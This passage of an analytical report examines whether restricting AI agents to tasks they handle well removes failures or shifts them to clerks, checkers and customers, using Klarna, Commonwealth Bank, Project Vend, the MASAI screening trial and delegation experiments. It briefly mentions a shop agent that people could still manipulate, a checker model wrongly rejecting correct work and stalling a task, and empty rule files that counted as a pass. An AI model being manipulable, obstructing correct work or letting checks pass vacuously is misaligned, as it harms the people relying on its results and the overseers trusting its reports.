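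Error rates can also drift without any obvious event. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), an account of a panel of practitioners, attributes some significant errors to gradual changes in meaning and in how systems represent text. Few organisations would notice this drift. According to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, 51% monitored only whether their agents were working in June, and 23% monitored whether the answers were right. The larger group would not detect a wrong refusal that was sent promptly and without an error message.

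The shop could have a clerk recheck 100 of the agent's routine decisions each week, chosen at random. If the agent's error rate is 1%, she will usually find one mistake or none. If the shop investigates whenever she finds four or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate jumps to 5%, this rule has a 74% chance of catching it in the first week. If the rate only doubles, to 2%, the alarm will take seven weeks on average. At 700 claims a day, the agent will have made several hundred extra mistakes by then. A larger sample would catch the increase sooner but take more of the clerk's time.

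The shop should check the clerks' decisions in the same way. If handling only disputes and fraud for a year has made the clerks less accurate than the agent, the shop should change how it divides the claims.

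## Does limiting an agent to what it does well reduce failures or move them?

A weekly recheck shows whether the agent or the clerks are getting worse at their own decisions. It doesn't show whether the shop was right to limit the agent, because much of the burden of a limit falls on other people, such as clerks left with harder claims, customers who have to phone twice, or a programmer who maintains the rules.

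### What to count

Failure displacement is a fall in errors at one step that is matched by new errors or extra work at another. To tell whether limiting an agent reduces failures or displaces them, an organisation has to compare the same kinds of case with and without the limit. It has to count wrong outcomes and measure the harm they do and the hours people spend, throughout the organisation.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, an agent that decides everything makes 53 errors. If the shop limits it to the 700 routine claims, it makes 7, so a report on the agent alone would show 46 fewer errors. But the clerks who now decide the other 300 claims make 18, and the shop's total falls by only 28, to 25. One way to express this is

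displaced share = 1 − (fall in the whole system's errors ÷ fall in the agent's errors),

which here is 1 − 28/46, or about 39%. A share of zero means that the failures really disappeared, and 100% means that they all came back somewhere else. If the clerks got worse at disputes, as in the earlier case where their error rate rose to 7.5%, the share would be 54%.

The displaced share leaves out the time clerks spend on the 300 claims they handle because of the limit. It also gives every error the same weight, although one wrong refund of €2,000 costs as much as forty of €50.

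The answer also depends on what the shop did before. Clerks working without an agent made 32 errors, so a shop that moves from clerks to a limited agent makes 7 fewer errors, and its clerks handle 700 fewer claims. A shop that limits a previously unrestricted agent makes 28 fewer errors but needs more of the clerks' time. Most published cases compare a new system with people, which doesn't show the effect of the limit itself.

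### Six places to look

A failure that disappears from the agent's own steps can come back in several places:

- Misrouted cases: a fraudulent claim looks routine, so the agent decides it anyway.
- Handovers: a photograph or a promise gets lost between the agent and the clerk.
- Residual cases: clerks who see only disputes get tired or out of practice, or each dispute takes them longer.
- Checkers: a clerk approves a bad decision or overturns a good one.
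- Faulty rules: the code that replaced the agent applies the wrong return period to every customer.
- Customers and other departments: a customer who gets nowhere with the agent phones the shop, asks their bank to reverse the payment, or gives up.

A shop could miss the last of these, since a customer who gives up leaves no wrong decision in the refund records. Anyone who believes the substitution myth expects the other work to stay the same, so they would have no reason to look in any of these places.

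### When automating most cases saves no work

Extra work is easier to calculate than extra errors. In the same paper as the benchmark of project reviews, Canale works out how much human work can remain before automation stops saving any. If the old arrangement needed no upkeep, people's total hours fall only when

φη + (1 − φ)μ + *r* + *b* < 1.

The symbols have these meanings:

- φ is the share of the original hours that went on the cases people will keep.
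- η is the time those cases take now, divided by the time they took before.
- μ is the share of the original time on the automated cases that people still spend checking them.
- *r* is the extra time spent on corrections, as a share of all the original hours.
- *b* is the regular upkeep of the system, also as a share of the original hours.

To save a fraction *d* of the hours, the left side has to be no more than 1 − *d*.

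Suppose an office gets 800 routine claims that take a clerk 6.25 minutes each and 200 hard ones that take 25 minutes each. Each group takes about 83 hours, or 167 hours in all, so the hard claims are 20% of the cases but half the work. The office gives the routine claims to an agent and has a clerk check each decision for five minutes, which takes 67 hours. The hard claims still take 83 hours, and somebody spends 20 hours maintaining the agent and its rules. People now work 170 hours, about three more than before, even though the agent decides 80% of the claims.

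In the formula, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 + 0.12 = 1.02. The result changes a lot with the checking and with how long the hard claims take:

| Arrangement | Human hours |
|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything | 167 |
| Agent decides routine claims, clerk checks each for 5 minutes | 170 |
| Clerk checks each for 2 minutes | 130 |
| Clerk checks one in ten for 5 minutes | 110 |
| Clerk checks one in ten, and hard claims take half as long again | 152 |
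| Clerk checks each for 2 minutes, and hard claims take half as long again | 172 |

Every row except the first includes the 20 hours of upkeep. The shop breaks even if each check takes 4.75 minutes. With no checks, it would still need 103 hours, so automating 80% of the cases can save at most 38% of the work unless the hard claims also take less time.

Canale proves that if longer cases are at least as likely as shorter ones to go to people, people's share of the hours is at least as large as their share of the cases. If people keep 20% of the cases and those take twice the average time, they keep 40% of the hours. If each of those cases then takes 50% longer, perhaps because the specialist has to reconstruct what the software did, people spend 60% of the hours that all the cases originally took.

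Canale also applied the account to an invented organisation with 140 full-time reviewers. The division of cases stayed the same in every scenario, but the staff required ranged from 43.5 to 168.9. In the scenario that required the fewest staff, the remaining cases took half as long as before and the system needed no upkeep. In the one that required the most, they took 50% longer than before and each case needed two extra hours of correction.

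Total hours can also fall while the hours for one kind of work rise. In another of Canale's examples, a team handles 95 reviews of one kind each month and 5 of another, and each kind needs 66 hours of upkeep. The team's total hours fall by 59%, but the hours for the rare kind rise from 120 to 174. The same might happen in a shop that has a special process for glass tables but sells three a month.

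All of Canale's figures are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real organisation for this purpose. The formula is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any organisation that records its hours fully, but it can't predict how long a clerk will take over a hard claim. It also has to be used with a count of errors, because a wrong refund that nobody notices takes no time to correct, and a shop can therefore save hours by missing more mistakes.

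### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Public figures on two large customer service deployments cover only parts of this account. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published figures on how much work its agent did. According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, the agent helped with two-thirds of customer service requests and did the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna estimated that the agent would improve profit by $40 million in a year.

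Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna started a trial in which customer service staff work from home, and Siemiatkowski said that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna kept its agent, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* also presents the change as an adjustment rather than a retreat.

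Siemiatkowski's remark about quality is an executive's judgement and doesn't include an error rate. The agent may have given poor answers or failed to hand over customers who needed a person, or the remaining staff may have been overstretched. But the remark shows that a company can report good figures for volume and cost while its chief executive is unhappy with the service.

The staffing figures allow a rough guess at φ. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" to whom Klarna still outsourced work. If that means 2,000 to 3,000 people, and they handled the other third of requests, then the two-thirds that the agent helped with accounted for only about 19% to 26% of the work. The figures are about a year apart, and those people may have been part-time or had other duties, so this only weakly suggests that the automated requests were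 the quick ones.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Finance Sector Union disagreed about whether a new AI voice bot had eliminated work. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of the bot. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to the union's *WIN*, staff said that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer phones.

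The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The union says management also admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months, but the bank didn't mention call volumes in its statement.

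The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) puts the contact centre's volume at about 50,000 phone calls a day, so the reported reduction of 2,000 a week is less than 1% of the total, and a small general rise in calls would more than cancel it. Divided among the 45 jobs, 2,000 calls come to about 44 a week each, which would fill a working week only if each call took around 50 minutes. Unless the bank was also counting on other savings, the reduction was much too small to justify the cuts.

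The employer planned its staffing around how many calls the bot had removed, when it needed to know how many were left. There is no evidence that the bot caused the extra calls, so this isn't a clear case of displacement.

By July 2026 the bank had a new system, built with Microsoft, for more than two million conversations a month. A central agent works out what the customer wants and routes the request. Simple questions go to a bot, regulated matters such as fraud disputes go through a fixed process, and customers who seem vulnerable go to a specialist, who gets the context and a summary. This is close to capability-based scoping, where an agent handles only what it does well.

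The bank told Tarre that in May 2026 about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. This self-reported figure covers one channel and comes without an error rate or a count of staff hours. It also doesn't show how many customers accepted a wrong answer or phoned about the same problem a week later.

### A shop that stopped losing money

Anthropic's Project Vend has results from before and after a change to the agent's tools and procedures. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to be worth hiring.

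For the second phase, the developers gave Claudius a customer records system, a stock list with purchase prices and a browser for comparing prices. The Decoder reports that they also made it follow procedures that required it to research and calculate prices, which it had previously guessed. A second agent took over merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls and sold it at margins above 40%. Anthropic reports that the business performed much better and that losing weeks became rare.

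These profits were measured, so they are better evidence than Klarna's statements, but Anthropic changed many things at once. It upgraded the models and opened machines in New York and London, and it acknowledges that the two phases were not clearly separated. Tungsten cubes, which lost money in the first phase, became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver. Anthropic credits the tools and procedures more than the agent that acted as chief executive, but we can't tell from the profits how much of the improvement came from the tools and procedures and how much came from the better models.

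Profit also doesn't measure everything that went wrong. Claudius still made legal errors and people could still manipulate it, and the profit figures alone don't show how many hours Anthropic and Andon Labs staff spent on the system. Anthropic describes a wide gap between "capable" and "completely robust". *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026, but this expansion is not evidence of fewer errors.

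Project Vend shows that some failures can be removed rather than moved. An agent that doesn't know what a cube cost may sell it at a loss. Once the agent has the purchase price and has to use it, the shop stops making that loss, and it is hard to see who else would bear it. But the developers mostly gave Claudius facts it had lacked and made it use them, rather than taking tasks away, so the result supports better tools and fixed procedures more than it supports limiting an agent to fewer tasks.

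### A trial that waited for the missed cancers

The best example of a randomised test of dividing work between a machine and people comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the standard method, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other, an AI system scored the images for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

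*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that this cut the screen-reading workload by 44.2%. That would mean about 12% of the images went to two radiologists, if none needed a third reading. The danger was that single readings would miss cancers among the other 88%, and that nobody would find out until the women fell ill.

The trial therefore counted interval cancers, where displaced failures should appear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* defines these as cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Counting only the cancers found at screening would not have been enough, because screening can find more tumours, including some that would never have caused illness, and still miss dangerous ones.

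Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The top of the interval is just below that limit, so the trial showed that the new division of work was not much worse on this measure. It did not show that it was better, although AusDoc reported in its headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%. The difference was about 11 women out of some 53,000 in each group,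 and the true effect could be an increase of up to 18%.

Failures could also have moved to the clinics that examine women after a suspicious result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The share of false alarms was 1.5% in both. So the clinics probably saw slightly more women, but there is no sign that they saw many more healthy ones.

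MASAI is much stronger evidence than Klarna's or the bank's figures because it randomly assigned women to the two methods. The groups were therefore similar at the start, and both were screened in the same period. The trial also followed the women for up to two years to find failures that the radiologists couldn't see. Its measure of working time is less complete, since the 44% cut in reading doesn't account for software upkeep or the clinics' work.

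The MASAI trial didn't compare a limited AI with a less limited one. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. So MASAI's radiologists might have been able to give up more of the work without fewer cancers being found. The review advises against pooling the trials, because they were designed to answer different questions.

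The result may not carry over to agents, for several reasons. A mammogram is a fixed image that the AI scores, while an agent chooses its own steps and can spend money along the way. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every woman's images, which is more human attention than most refund claims would get. Fraudsters will also reword a claim to get a lower score, whereas tumours don't adapt to the scoring. Sweden's health system eventually finds out which women had cancer, but a shop may never learn that it paid a dishonest customer. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a related distinction within medicine between tasks in which AI flags something in an image and open-ended reasoning about a patient, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit for breast screening and colonoscopy.

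### Improvements that don't add up

Even if each limit on an agent helps when a shop tests it alone, the limits together may not. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, tested this with Jev, a small model that only makes bounded decisions, such as choosing from a list or judging whether a result is acceptable. They took selected decisions away from an agent's main model and gave them to Jev. One of their tests used ALFWorld's simulated household chores, with GPT-5.4 mini as the main model:

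| Decisions made by Jev | Tasks completed out of 134 |
|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| Where to search | 120 |
| What to do with an object in hand | 104 |
| Whether to pick an object up | 90 |
| Where to search, and what to do with an object in hand | 130 |
| Where to search, and whether to pick an object up | 110 |

If the effects added up, giving Jev both the search and the object in hand would have produced 107 + 13 − 3 = 117 completed tasks, but it produced 130. A developer who tested one decision at a time would have rejected the second change, although it was the best one to combine with the first. The two changes probably work better together because a good decision about an object is useful only after the agent has found it.

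Other decisions interfered with each other. In one task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. When Jev chose only where to search, the agent reached the desk, picked up the clock and used the lamp. When Jev also decided whether to pick things up, the search worked as well as before and the agent reached the same desk. The failure moved to the next stage, where Jev repeatedly declined to take the clock and the agent ran out of steps.

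Having Jev check finished work also gave mixed results. On 280 spreadsheet tasks, its checks raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered the rates of the other five models by 2.5 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, the strong model GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly left some cells blank. Jev rejected the result, and the model filled the cells with "Keep", which made the answer wrong. The smallest drop, seven tasks, could be chance, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that human reviewers do more harm than good once the work is mostly right.

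Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of Jev's judgement separately from that of their changes to the workflow around it. On 133 questions about office documents, GPT-5.4 mini answered 20 correctly. It answered 28 correctly when code recalculated the answer, and 29 with a further check by either Jev or the main model. The code accounted for eight of the nine additional correct answers, so anyone who compared only the first and last versions would have given the checker too much credit.

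These results concern software handing decisions to other software, with no clerks or customers involved. Wu and colleagues tried only some of the possible combinations. In the household tasks, they also changed which model received which instructions, so the figures compare whole arrangements and not just the quality of Jev's decisions. But the gap between 130 and 110 completed tasks is large, and it came from changing which one extra decision they handed over. A shop that limits its agent in five ways should test all five limits together.

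### How good is the evidence for each route?

The evidence for displacement is uneven. The grades in this table are for whether failures take each route, not for how many do.

| Where failures go | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands; many experiments on people with AI advice; Jev's checks lowered the scores of five models out of six | Strong |
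| Handovers | 58,000 runs in which one model continued another's work; a field experiment with customer service workers | Strong between models, moderate for people |
| Misrouted cases | Agents' uncertainty only partly separates their right steps from their wrong ones | Moderate |
| Residual cases | Long cases keep a large share of the hours; doctors did worse without AI in Poland but not in Norway | Moderate for hours, weak for lost skill |
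| Faulty rules | Single incidents, such as empty rule files that counted as a pass | Weak |
| Customers and other departments | More repeat contacts after workers took over chats with frustrated customers; the dispute over the bank's calls | Weak |

The effect of misrouted cases on the failure rate can be calculated with certainty if the misrouting rate is known, but operators of deployed systems don't publish that rate. A wrong rule repeats its mistake, but a handful of incidents isn't enough to show whether rules go wrong more often than the agents they replaced.

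The weak grade for customers and other departments isn't reassuring, because the team that runs the agent could have many such failures without knowing.

Limits can work, and the six cases together don't show otherwise. MASAI moved work away from people on a large scale without a large increase in missed cancers. Alibaba's block on dangerous memory copies ended those incidents, and no new kind was reported in their place. On present evidence, the failures that a limit moves elsewhere sometimes do more harm than the limit does good, but nobody has measured how often this happens with agents.

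### A trial for agents

A large retailer or bank with, say, 60 customer service teams could measure it. The company would send each new customer to a team at random, so that every team got the same mix of cases, and would assign the teams at random to three arrangements for a year:

1. Clerks decide every claim that code can't settle.
2. An agent decides all of those claims, and asks a clerk when it chooses to.
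3. The same agent decides only the kinds of claim on which it has tested well, and clerks decide the rest.

Comparing the second and third arrangements shows the effect of limiting the agent. The first arrangement shows whether the company should be using the agent at all. Both groups with an agent need the same model, tools, payment caps and spending limits. Otherwise, the trial would repeat Project Vend's problem of changing several things at once.

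The company should randomise teams rather than single claims, because a clerk who worked under two arrangements would carry practice and fatigue from one into the other. The arrangements would also share a queue, so a backlog caused by one would delay claims under the other.

At the end of each month, experienced clerks would judge a random sample of finished claims, including those that drew no complaint, without knowing which arrangement had produced them. To find failures that surface later, as interval cancers do after a clear screening, the company would also follow each customer across every channel for perhaps 90 days and count repeat calls, reversed card payments and abandoned claims.

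Canale recommends separately recording the hours spent on ordinary checks, hard cases, corrections and upkeep, including time spent by suppliers and other departments, and counting each hour once. Canale would report both the total hours and the hours needed for a comparable set of cases, since a fall in total hours can reflect fewer cases rather than successful automation. To test whether skills decline, every clerk could decide the same 100 old claims at the start of the year and a similar 100 at the end.

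If an unrestricted agent gets 5.3% of claims wrong and the limited arrangement gets 2.5% wrong, as in the example of 1,000 claims, reviewers need to judge about 750 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 3% and 2.5%, they need about 17,000 from each. Both sample sizes assume that claims are independent, but claims handled by the same team tend to turn out alike, so reviewers would need more. A single shop could therefore detect a large benefit from limiting its agent, but probably not a small one.

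The company should decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, it could require the arrangement with the limited agent to make fewer errors and lose less money than an unrestricted agent, and to use fewer hours than clerks working without an agent. A fall in the agent's own errors would not by itself count as success.

The trial's length is a bigger problem than its cost. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, and agents would go through several generations in that time. Even in a one-year trial, the company would probably want to replace the model. It could do so on the same day in both groups that use an agent, then retest to set which kinds of claim the limited agent may decide. The trial would then measure the effect of limiting an agent to what it currently does well, rather than the effect of an outdated list of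 permitted tasks.
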